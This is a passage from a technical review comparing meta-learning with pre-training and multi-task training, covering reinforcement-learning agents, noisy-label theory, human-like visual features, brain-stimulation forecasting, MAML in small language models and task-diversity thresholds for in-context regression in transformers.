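
This is the best evidence here that meta-learning helps when an agent has to discover hidden information in a new task. The evidence is strongest for Mastermind. The ten-point lead on mazes has a margin of error of about nine points from the choice of 256 test mazes alone, if the two results are independent.

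Mastermind may also be less new than it seems, since Wordle requires the same kind of reasoning from feedback on guesses. Another disadvantage for the baseline was that it had never trained with a record of earlier attempts. Lin and colleagues also didn't fine-tune it on the test games, so their experiment doesn't show whether meta-training would beat the procedure Mandi and colleagues recommend.

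*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) does include a comparison with fine-tuning. Its agent receives a few expert demonstrations of a new environment, finds the situations in them most similar to its current one, and uses a transformer to choose an action based on them. On unseen robot tasks and games, it outperformed JAT, a larger general-purpose agent, even after JAT had been fine-tuned on demonstrations from those environments.

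That result favours adaptation with fixed weights, but the training may not be the cause. Sridhar and colleagues also tested a rule that finds the most similar situation in the demonstrations and copies the expert's action. This rule uses no neural network policy and no earlier training tasks, yet it matched or beat existing general-purpose agents. JAT barely improved with fine-tuning, so a few demonstrations may be too little data for updating a large network, whereas Mandi and colleagues gave their agents far more practice.

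More replications would help settle these disagreements. He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 robot-learning papers. In 145 papers, the experiment isolated what was supposed to transfer. Only 15 of those papers also reported how much results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications.

### Task diversity when training continues

These experiments fine-tune only once, on one new task. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps updating its weights through a series of new task distributions. This amounts to multi-task training followed by repeated fine-tuning, with no meta-learning objective.

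They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. A task has three parts that the experimenters can vary separately:

- the layout of the walls and objects
- the objects that the recipe uses
- the structure of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which others

The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects stay the same across tasks, so the agent can learn them once and reuse them.

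Seth and colleagues first trained agents on one distribution and then switched to another. They measured the transfer gap,

$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where $S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$ is the success rate at the end of training on one distribution and $S_{\text{start}}(d_i)$ is the rate at the start of the next. More varied training brought the gap close to zero for all three parts of a task. With enough recipe structures in training, agents began on new structures at about the level they had reached on the old ones. In a simpler world with continuous movement, the gap shrank from about −0.95 with one training recipe to −0.5 with 1,000, so about half of the loss remained.

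They then trained agents on ten distributions in a row, each with $n$ layouts and $n$ recipe structures. With $n = 16$, success at the end of training on each distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n = 256$, it was 0.79 on the third and only 0.81 on the tenth. Agents trained with high diversity started well on each new distribution but learned little more from it. A policy's success at the start of a new task therefore does not reliably predict its success after further training.

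The plateau also appeared with larger networks, with a transformer, and in Kinetix, a physics-based game with randomly generated tasks. Three continual-learning methods failed to remove it: replacing little-used units in the network, returning to earlier distributions for more practice, and giving each distribution its own output layer. Most of these longer experiments used only three random seeds.

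Meanwhile, agents improved on the first distribution without practising it again. With $n = 256$, their success on it rose from 0.77 just after training on it to 0.93 after all ten distributions. Seth and colleagues infer that the agents keep learning structure that all the distributions share, but lose the ability to learn what is specific to a new one. Shared structure can't fully explain the improvement, because it should help as much on a new distribution as on the first, and agents still started at only about 0.8 on new distributions. They must also have retained something specific to the first distribution, which fits another suggestion in the paper, that early tasks shape an agent's features and bias what it learns later.

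Too little practice per task could also contribute to the plateau. Raising $n$ from 16 to 256 increases the number of combinations of layout and recipe structure from 256 to 65,536. If the number of training steps per distribution stays the same, the agent practises each combination far less often. Giving the agents with the most diverse tasks more steps on each distribution would show how much of the plateau comes from reduced practice.

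## Comparisons with the training data or the labels held equal

Many conditions vary between runs in the studies so far, including the amount of practice per task. A few studies hold more of these conditions equal by giving both methods the same labels or the same training tasks, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the algorithm.

### Counting the information in labels

Guan and colleagues, who object that the pre-training baseline needs more annotation than 5-way tasks do, also try to compare the two at equal cost. They call the baseline whole-class training. They fix an annotation budget $H$ and calculate how many of $m$ images, spread evenly over $C$ classes, would then have the correct label:

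$$m' = \frac{m}{C}\,e^{H/m}.$$

The labels are guesses when $H = 0$, with one in $C$ correct, and they are all correct when $H = m \ln C$.

This formula puts a classifier with many classes at a disadvantage. If the budget is just enough to label every image in a 5-way problem, the formula implies that a 64-way classifier gets correct labels for about 8% of its images (5 in 64). With the same budget, an annotator could instead label 39% of the images correctly and skip the rest, since $\ln 5/\ln 64 \approx 0.39$, and a classifier would probably learn much more from those labels.

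Guan and colleagues then apply two existing theorems, which bound the gap between training error and test error. Each bound shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. For whole-class training, the examples are the correctly labelled images. For meta-learning they are tasks. If each task has $C_2$ classes with $k$ images per class, counting support and query images together, and no image appears in two tasks, then $m'$ images make $m'/(kC_2)$ tasks. With $C_1$ classes in whole-class training, the main terms of the two bounds are

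$$M\sqrt{\frac{C_1\ln(1/\delta)}{2m\,e^{H/m}}} \quad\text{and}\quad M\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_2^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m\,e^{H/m}}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Meta-learning therefore has the tighter bound when

$$C_2^2\,k < C_1.$$

One factor of $C_2$ comes from the labelling formula and the other from grouping images into tasks. The table shows whether the condition holds for 5-way tasks.

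| Training tasks | $C_2^2\,k$ | $C_1$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1-shot, one query image per class | 50 | 1,628 | holds |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot, one query image per class | 50 | 64 | holds narrowly |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot, one query image per class | 150 | 64 | fails |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot, 16 query images per class | 425 | 64 | fails |

The paper's figure of 1,628 covers all Omniglot classes. Its training split has only 800, but the condition still holds easily. On miniImageNet, the condition holds only for unusually small query sets. Chen and colleagues used 16 query images per class, and with that many the condition fails even in the 1-shot case.

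The condition also applies only when labels are scarce. There can't be more correct labels than images, so for 5-way tasks the formula holds only up to $H = m \ln 5$. If every label is correct, whole-class training has $m$ examples while meta-learning has only $m/10$ tasks in the 1-shot case, so the main term is about three times smaller for whole-class training. The theory therefore doesn't favour meta-learning on the fully labelled benchmarks where pre-training had caught up.

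### Why a tighter bound does not prove lower error

An upper bound only limits how bad a result can be. If one method's error is at most 0.5 and another's is at most 0.9, the second method could still have the lower error.

These bounds limit only the gap between training and test error, not the error itself. A network that guesses on every image has a high error but no such gap. The bound for whole-class training applies to new images of the training classes, while the bound for meta-learning applies to new tasks from the training distribution. Few-shot benchmarks measure accuracy on new classes, which neither bound covers.

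Another problem with the proof is that it drops a term that depends on how much removing a single image can change the trained network's loss. For that term to be negligible, this change must shrink faster than $1/m$ as the dataset grows, but Guan and colleagues assume only that it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$.

In their experiments on three-dimensional objects, they compared MAML with whole-class training on ModelNet40, which has 40 classes, and ShapeNetCore, which has 55, using the budget for 5-way labels. MAML led by 2.4 to 4.4 points in all four comparisons. The condition requires more than 50 training classes for 1-shot tasks and more than 150 for 5-shot tasks, so at most one comparison, the 1-shot one on ShapeNetCore, could meet it. They take the results as support for the theory, but MAML's lead in the other comparisons must have some other explanation.

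A test on Omniglot gives better support for the condition. With the same limited budget, Guan and colleagues increased the number of classes per task and images per class, and MAML's accuracy fell towards that of whole-class training.

### Training on wrong labels

Guan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that does not use the budget formula. They corrupted a random share of the training labels and trained both methods on the corrupted data, using the same four-layer network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

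| Corrupted labels | Omniglot, whole-class | Omniglot, MAML | miniImageNet, whole-class | miniImageNet, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.51 | 94.46 | 47.04 | 46.81 |
| 15% | 82.44 | 91.58 | 38.92 | 41.63 |
| 30% | 64.65 | 80.72 | 29.68 | 37.51 |

The two methods tie on both datasets when the labels are clean. At 30% noise, MAML leads by 16 points on Omniglot and by 8 on miniImageNet. These gaps are much larger than most differences between the methods on standard benchmarks, and differences in the data can't explain them.

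ANIL, which adapts only the last layer in the inner loop, did as well as MAML at every noise level. This suggests that much of the noise's effect falls on the last layer. Guan and colleagues checked this by comparing each layer's outputs from one epoch to the next. With 15% noise on Omniglot, every layer of the whole-class network became less stable. In the meta-learners, the instability was mostly in the last layer, which they refit for each task anyway.

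However, the whole-class network used the same training settings as MAML, and it may have needed different ones, such as an earlier stopping point, to avoid memorising wrong labels. It was also not an especially strong baseline, since it scored 47.0% on clean miniImageNet, about eight points below what Tian and colleagues reached with a network of the same depth and width.

Labels are unavoidably noisy when a program has to generate them without human labels. MINO, a method by Guan and colleagues for this case, groups unlabelled images into clusters and treats each cluster as a class. It reached 93.8% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, close to MAML with true labels. Accuracy fell to 74.3% when they replaced its meta-learning with whole-class training. The size of some of these gaps is uncertain because the scores listed for the full method in this comparison are identical to those another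 table gives for a competing method, Meta-GMVAE. But the drop is large enough to suggest that meta-learning helps here.

### The same tasks, with and without learning to learn

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a meta-learner and a multi-task model on the same tasks to find out which would represent images more like people do.

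The tasks come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Applied to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, it produced features that respond to concepts such as fabric items or small animals. Each feature defines one task, predicting whether and how strongly an image activates it. This gave 7,251 training tasks on about 118,000 photographs.

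Both models receive image features from a frozen, pre-trained encoder and pass them through a trainable linear layer. They differ in what comes next:

- In the meta-learner, the layer feeds a small transformer that sees 120 images in a row, all from one task. After each prediction it receives the correct answer, so it has to work out from experience which concept defines the task.
- In the multi-task model, the layer feeds a separate linear output for each of the 7,251 tasks. The model therefore always knows which task it faces and never has to infer it.

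After training, Demircan and colleagues kept only the linear layer and tested how well its output predicted human judgements, human learning and brain activity. In the odd-one-out tests, people saw three images and chose the one that fitted least. The predicted choice is the image left over when the two most similar images, by cosine similarity, are paired. In the learning tests, people discovered a hidden rule from feedback, and a simple regression on the model's features had to predict their choices trial by trial. The score for these behavioural tests was

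$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{negative log-likelihood of the human choices under the model}}{\text{negative log-likelihood under random guessing}}.$$

All experiments were repeated with four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder. The table gives the number of encoders for which the meta-learned features performed clearly better.

| Test | Participants | Ahead of the original encoder | Ahead of the multi-task model |
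|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, everyday objects | 12,340 | 4 | 4 |
| Odd one out, all three images from one class | 448 | 3 | 2 |
| Odd one out, two images from one class | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Odd one out, three different classes | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Learning a category | 91 | 4 | 4 |
| Learning which images earn rewards | 82 | 2 | 2 |
| Activity in high-level visual brain areas | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the behavioural tests, the meta-learner beat the multi-task model in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were the masked autoencoder and CLIP when all three images came from one class, and the masked autoencoder and SigLIP2 on reward learning.

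The margins are harder to judge. For behaviour, Demircan and colleagues report the probability that one model is the better fit for more people than the other. In comparisons with the original encoders, this probability was above 0.99 in most cases, 0.94 for category learning with SigLIP2, and between 0.51 and 0.62 in the three cases without a clear winner. A probability near 1 means the winner is almost certain, but its advantage can still be small. In the brain data, the meta-learner's lead over the multi-task model was significant in all seven high-level areas with every encoder, but the test measures consistency across sessions within three people, so it provides little evidence about people in general.

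### What the multi-task comparison held equal

The comparison with the multi-task model is more informative than the one with the original encoders. All the tasks come from CLIP, so any model trained on them could learn some of what CLIP learned from human captions. This could make its features more human-like even without meta-learning, but the multi-task model was trained on the same tasks and could benefit in the same way.

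The multi-task model has a different disadvantage. Its shared layer and its outputs are both linear, and the shared layer has as many dimensions as the encoder's features. If the shared layer's output is stretched or rotated, the task outputs can undo the change exactly, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. Multi-task training therefore does little to determine the distances between images, but the odd-one-out tests depend entirely on those distances. The transformer makes its predictions by comparing images with each other, so its training should do more to organise the distances.

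One result suggests that the choice of baseline matters. With CLIP on reward learning, the meta-learned features were no better than the original ones but still beat the multi-task features, probably because multi-task training had made the features worse. A fairer baseline would predict each task from the cosine similarity between an image and a learned example of the concept, so that its training also depended on distances.

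The amount of training may differ too. Both models used a batch size of 4,096. If that means 4,096 sequences for the meta-learner and 4,096 single images for the multi-task model, the meta-learner received 120 times as many answers per update.

The gain in the behavioural tests also depended on the training tasks. Demircan and colleagues trained meta-learners on two other families of tasks. One used CLIP's raw activations, which mix several concepts. The other used sparse features from an earlier layer of CLIP, which respond to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Both families generally produced less human-like behaviour than the original tasks, although the raw-activation tasks did about as well in the learning tests with SigLIP2 and CLIP. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the tasks need to be about separate, high-level concepts. But the original family had 7,251 tasks, compared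 with 768 from the raw activations and 499 from the earlier layer, so the number of tasks could explain part of the difference. None of the three families consistently gave the best predictions of brain activity.

Also, a representation that predicts human choices well may not be the best one for solving new tasks, because it may reproduce people's mistakes. The study supports the claim that meta-learning and multi-task training produce different representations in the same layer, but it doesn't show which representation would give higher few-shot accuracy.

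### Predicting the brain's response to stimulation

*Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) measures performance on new tasks directly. It uses recordings from 40 sessions in which researchers stimulated the brains of two macaques with light, and each session is one task. The model receives 20 milliseconds of brain activity and predicts the activity up to 164 milliseconds ahead, including the response to the stimulation. Sessions differ in the location of the light, the timing of its pulses and the number of working electrodes.

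The model forecasts each channel as a weighted sum of learned curves. A list of 15 numbers, the stimulation context, adjusts these curves to the session, and a separate linear encoder for each session maps its electrodes into a common space. Bryan and colleagues compared three ways of training this kind of model:

- Single-session training starts from scratch on the new session.
- Co-adaptation, the simpler form of pre-training, trains the shared network on 20 earlier sessions and learns each session's context at the same time as everything else.
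- Their version of MAML repeatedly resets the context, fits it to 300 trials with the rest of the network frozen, and then updates the network to lower the error on other trials.

They tested on the remaining 20 sessions and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The table gives results with 1,000 calibration trials from each new session. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in brain activity that the forecast explains.

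| Training | Mean $R^2$ | Sessions with $R^2$ below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | 0.167 | 18 of 40 |
| Co-adaptation | 0.345 | 7 of 40 |
| MAML | 0.397 | 7 of 40 |

MAML had the highest average at every calibration size, and its lead over co-adaptation was always statistically significant. But pre-training of either kind produced most of the improvement over single-session training. Co-adaptation accounted for 0.178 of the total gain of 0.230 and reduced the number of poor sessions as much as MAML did. With 5,000 calibration trials, MAML's 0.424 was no longer significantly better than the 0.398 from single-session training.

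Bryan and colleagues write that the comparison with co-adaptation isolates the contribution of the meta-learning objective. It nearly does, because both methods use the same architecture and the same earlier sessions. Co-adaptation also has a separate context for each session, so, unlike pooled training on sine waves, it doesn't have to fit contradictory tasks with one fixed function.

But the two methods also adapt differently to a new session. Co-adaptation fits the context and the encoder together, while the MAML version fits the context in an inner loop and the encoder in an outer loop. The difference of 0.052 therefore combines the effects of the starting point and the adaptation procedure. On miniImageNet, a pre-trained network scored 25% or 60% depending on the adaptation procedure. Running both procedures from both starting points would separate the effects.

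The new sessions also closely resemble the training sessions. Brain responses to stimulation have a similar shape across sessions, and a model trained on one animal adapted about as well to the other animal as to new sessions from the first. The result is good evidence that MAML can help within a family of similar tasks, but all 40 sessions come from two animals and one type of stimulation.

### MAML inside language-model training

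The evidence from text is thinner. In their GPT-2 experiment, Miranda and colleagues found no difference between MAML and pre-training, but this was a single comparison on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They count it as one "no difference" decision under the one-point rule and leave it out of their summary of average effect sizes. The result fits the near-ties on many image benchmarks, but it can't establish that the methods are equivalent on text.

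Miranda and colleagues also point out that MAML needs extra memory, which makes it hard to use with large models. Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, reduce this cost by adapting only a small classifier on top of the language model. They trained four models with between 11 million and 570 million parameters. About half the training batches were ordinary next-word prediction, and the other half were few-shot tasks made from the same English text:

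1. Choose 32 words and collect four support sentences that contain each one.
2. Hide the chosen word in every sentence.
3. In the inner loop, take ten gradient steps on the small classifier, which has to identify the missing word from the 32 candidates. The language model stays fixed.
4. Test the adapted classifier on new sentences and update the language model to lower its error.

The baseline had the same architecture and trained for the same number of steps, 6,000, all on next-word prediction. The table compares the two models on held-out text by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word or word fragment (lower is better). It also gives the relative change in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when the models learn to find names of people, places and organisations. These figures cover languages with their own data for fine-tuning.

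| Parameters | Perplexity, baseline | Perplexity, with MAML | F1 change, new classifier only | F1 change, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 786.9 | 422.4 | −8.3% | −3.0% |
| 65 million | 80.3 | 113.8 | +2.2% | 0.0% |
| 181 million | 77.9 | 78.6 | +1.9% | +2.3% |
| 570 million | 49.9 | 66.6 | +6.2% | +4.8% |

MAML made perplexity worse at every size except the smallest, by 42% for the 65-million-parameter model and by 34% for the largest. This is expected, since the MAML models had only about half as much training in next-word prediction. Name recognition improved in the two larger models. In the largest, when only the classifier was new, F1 rose from 0.366 to 0.420 on English but fell from 0.034 to 0.023 on one of the two Chinese datasets.

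The results for Tagalog and Cebuano, which were used only for testing, are inconsistent. After full fine-tuning of the largest model, one table shows a gain of 8.1% and another shows a loss of 8.0%. When only a new classifier was trained, the 65-million-parameter model improved from 0.088 to 0.221, but the largest model gained much less. Africa and colleagues ran each condition with a single random seed, so differences of a few per cent could easily be due to chance.

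They also report that the MAML models reached the baseline's training loss 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner. Their published pseudocode suggests this loss averages both kinds of batch. Guessing at random among 32 words gives a loss of $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$, which is below the baseline's final loss of 3.69 for the largest model. Adding such easy tasks would lower the average even if next-word prediction didn't improve, and the higher perplexity suggests it didn't.

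It is also unclear whether the models learned to use the support sentences. In the two middle-sized models, accuracy on the query sentences rose above 40%, but accuracy on the support sentences after adaptation stayed at 6 or 7%, where guessing gives about 3%. A classifier that learned the task from its support set should do at least as well on those sentences as on new ones. Either the two figures measure different things, or the models answered the queries largely without the support set, as networks did in the pose-prediction benchmark.

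Africa and colleagues matched the number of training steps, though they describe their comparison as equal in compute. An episode and a next-word batch don't necessarily require the same amount of compute. The MAML models each took 10 to 25 hours on four A100 GPUs (40 to 100 GPU-hours), and the paper gives no times for the baselines.

The data were not fully equal either. Both kinds of model trained on the same kind of text, but only the MAML models were trained to identify hidden words. That training alone could improve name recognition, because both tasks depend on what kind of word fits a context. To test this, a third model could be trained on the same hidden-word tasks with a permanent output for each word and no inner loop, much like the multi-task model in the image study. If it recognised names as well as the MAML models did, the gain would come from the extra task, not from MAML.

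## Linear regression: how many tasks it takes to learn a general method

In the language-model experiment, it was unclear whether the models used the support sentences. This is easier to check in linear regression, where each task is a list of slopes that turns inputs into an answer. For a known family of such tasks, we can calculate the best prediction from any set of examples. Comparing a trained network's predictions with that calculation shows whether the network has learned to solve the whole family or only its training tasks.

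### Learning while the weights stay fixed

The networks in this section adapt by in-context learning. As in RL², the weights stay fixed on a new task, and the model reads the examples as part of its input and then predicts the next answer. The model is usually a transformer, a network whose attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on earlier positions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, describe in-context learning as the result of meta-learning a learning algorithm.

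Like MAML, this training lowers the error on items that follow some examples of the same task. We can therefore ask what assumptions each method builds in about which tasks are likely, and whether those assumptions depend on the number of training tasks.

MAML and transformers may need different numbers of tasks to learn a general method, because MAML learns only a starting point for gradient descent, while a transformer has to learn the adaptation procedure itself. This gives the transformer more freedom to specialise. In linear regression, a transformer can store a collection of separate training tasks, but a MAML initialisation can't, because it is a single list of slopes. Deep networks trained with MAML can also memorise tasks, as in pose prediction, but the numbers of tasks reported below are for transformers, so we can't infer from them how many MAML would need.

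### Two reference learners

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of $M$ regression tasks. Each task has eight slopes $w$, drawn once from a standard normal distribution. A training sequence comes about as follows:

1. Pick one of the $M$ tasks at random.
2. Draw 16 inputs, each a list $x$ of eight standard normal numbers.
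3. Compute each answer as $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise with variance 0.25.
4. Have the network predict every answer from its input and the pairs before it.

The inputs and noise are new each time, but the slopes always come from the same $M$ lists. At test time, the network also receives tasks with new slopes from the same normal distribution.

These tasks are mutually exclusive, so a network has to use the examples, but it can do so in two quite different ways.

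The specialised learner knows the $M$ training tasks and assumes that the current task is one of them. It averages their slopes, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples better:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE.

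Ridge regression stores no training tasks. It fits slopes to the examples and pulls them towards zero:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists their answers. This is the best possible method when the slopes can be any draw from the normal distribution.

The two learners can give very different estimates when there is only one slope to learn. Suppose the training tasks have slopes +1 and −1, the new task has slope 0.5, and the only example is $x=1$, $y=0.5$. The squared errors of the two stored slopes are 0.25 and 2.25, so their weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$, or 98.2% and 1.8%. The specialised learner estimates the slope as $0.982 - 0.018 \approx 0.96$. Ridge regression estimates it as $0.5/1.25 = 0.40$. The table gives both learners' estimates after one such example and after four, for this task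 and for a task that was in training.

| True slope | Examples | Specialised learner | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

More examples from the new task only make the specialised learner more confident in a wrong answer. On the training task, it is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression is still 20% too low. The specialised learner has the lowest possible training loss for any finite $M$, so minimising the training loss always favours specialising. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss, although the difference shrinks as $M$ grows.

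### The task-diversity threshold

The main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it matched the specialised learner, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to outperform the specialised learner on new tasks, and its error gradually approached that of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues found a sharper change when they kept the tasks the same and trained on two or four times as many sequences. With between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra training made the network more specialised, and its predictions moved away from ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) or more, the predictions moved closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses the task-diversity threshold, and they infer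 that with unlimited data the gradual change in accuracy would become an abrupt switch.

A network trained on 1,024 tasks already does better on new tasks than the specialised learner, but further training on those tasks moves it away from the general method. The threshold is therefore higher than the smallest number of tasks that gives any success on new ones.

Doubling the number of training steps had much the same effect as doubling the batch size, and put the threshold in the same place. Drawing the slopes from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, also put the threshold there. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. After training on 32 tasks, the transformer did no better on them than the specialised learner. With 1,024 it did better than that learner but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

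A network that remembered its training tasks imprecisely might also do fairly well on new ones. To test this, the researchers replaced each task stored by the specialised learner with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer had a lower error on new tasks than this blurred version, so imprecise memory alone doesn't explain its performance.

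### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, the penalty on large weights, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. More weight decay also made predictions beyond the threshold less like those of ridge regression, so networks learned a general method from fewer tasks but were less accurate.

Larger networks can need more tasks to learn a general method. The threshold for a four-layer transformer was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, roughly an eighth of the threshold for the eight-layer network. Making the four-layer network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Greater capacity probably makes it easier to store the training tasks, until something other than capacity sets the limit.

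The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of slopes. With 8, 16 and 32 slopes, and noise scaled to match, it was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per slope. By contrast, the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with the number of slopes.

Other studies find the change at very different numbers of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also uses eight slopes and 16 examples, but with half the noise variance and a two-layer transformer. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) analyses simplified attention models with 24 input dimensions and predicts a crossover between memorising and generalising at about 40 tasks.

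| Learner | Dimensions | Number of tasks where behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues, two layers | 8 | 128 to 362 |
| *Single-index Targets*, simplified attention | 24 | about 40 |

The criteria differ between rows. Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the effect of adding data changes, while Carroll and colleagues compared fully trained networks with the two reference learners. Even so, differences this large suggest that no fixed number of regression tasks is enough for every learner.

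The simplest models may need few tasks because they can't specialise. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) studies linear attention, which leaves out a transformer's nonlinear steps, and measures its change from memorising to generalising in tasks per dimension. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that this linear model can't represent the specialised learner exactly.

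Suppose each task has a single slope, and a model can only predict $c\,x_{\text{new}}\,(x y)$ from one example, where $c$ is a learned number. The expected error depends on the training slopes only through their average square. This average is 1 both for the slopes +1 and −1 and for slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the model learns the same $c$ from those two tasks as from infinitely many tasks with normally distributed slopes. A model that can store the two slopes separately can lower its training loss further, which makes a general method harder to obtain.

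### Whether the general method lasts

Below the threshold, a network can learn the general method and then lose it. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge" and credit Panwar and colleagues with observing it first. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the specialised learner. With 362 tasks or more, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it until training ended.

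Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. Ridge regression is simpler, while the specialised learner fits the training tasks better. After $n$ training samples, the theory favours the simpler solution as long as

$$\frac{\log n}{n} > \frac{\text{difference in loss}}{\text{difference in complexity}}.$$

With a complexity difference of 10, the preference switches at about 9,100 samples if the loss difference is 0.01, and at about 117,000 if it is 0.001. Adding training tasks delays the switch because it brings the two losses closer together and makes the specialised learner more complex.

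The left side shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so on this theory ridge regression should always be replaced eventually. Carroll and colleagues couldn't establish why this didn't happen above 362 tasks. The network may lack the capacity to store so many tasks, or may become less able to change late in training. Ordinary training may also not follow the Bayesian theory. They also considered whether the networks needed more training, but this is less likely because, near the threshold, the error on new tasks reached its lowest point well before training ended.

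Raventós and colleagues had also tested for undertraining. They gave their small network eight times the original data, and the threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network took longer to get closest to ridge regression as $M$ grew, with the time roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$. With more tasks, it kept approaching ridge regression for all 2 million steps. They took this break in the pattern as evidence of a real change in how the network learns.

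Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more general. They trained transformers on regression with 256 and 512 tasks, enough for the general method to last through 100,000 steps. The networks kept moving closer to ridge regression, but they moved closer to the specialised learner even faster, which would be missed by measuring only the distance to ridge regression.

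This is a good objection to inferring permanence from a falling distance to ridge regression. It doesn't establish that the networks would eventually specialise, since they were still approaching both reference learners when training stopped. Wurgaft and colleagues think a reversal is likely with much longer training, but their own theory leaves room for doubt. It predicts a switch after

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

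training steps. Here $C$ is a penalty for the specialised learner's extra complexity, $\Delta L$ is its advantage in training loss, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. With very many tasks, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and $N^*$ can approach infinity.

They tested the prediction on a simpler family of tasks, in which a model is shown balls from one of $M$ urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The time to the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of urns. The exponent of 0.47 refers to an earlier moment, when a network is closest to ridge regression, whereas the switch is when it is equally far from both learners, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The theory fitted the networks' behaviour well overall, but with a constant learning rate some runs levelled off before specialising fully, which the theory doesn't predict.

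Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, propose two thresholds instead of one. Their tasks are Markov chains, random rules in which the next state depends only on the current one. Below the lower threshold, a two-layer transformer learned the specialised solution without reaching the best general one. Above it, the best general solution appeared and later disappeared, after a period that grew roughly as

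$$\frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^{2}},$$

where $K$ is the number of chains and $K_2$ the upper threshold. Halving the distance to the upper threshold makes the general solution last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that it lasts indefinitely above $K_2$, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

The strongest claim that generality is temporary comes from Cagnetta and Christensen. In their model, a topic is a set of probabilities over $K$ words, and each training document contains words from one of $D$ topics. The general rule estimates a word's probability after $t$ words as

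$$\frac{\text{times the word has appeared} + 1}{t + K}.$$

The general rule works for any topic, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on $D$. The specialised solution stores all $D$ topics and emerges only once the training words outnumber the roughly $DK$ probabilities to be learned. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, that is about 16,000 words of training text. The period in which the general rule is the better choice therefore grows in proportion to the number of topics, but remains finite.

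Small transformers followed both predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will inevitably lose the general rule as the data grow, unless a limit on the network or its training prevents it. Their experiments varied the amount of training text and stopped each run when the error on the training topics was lowest, so they test the effect of more data, not simply of longer training. The result is for word prediction, and regression may behave differently.

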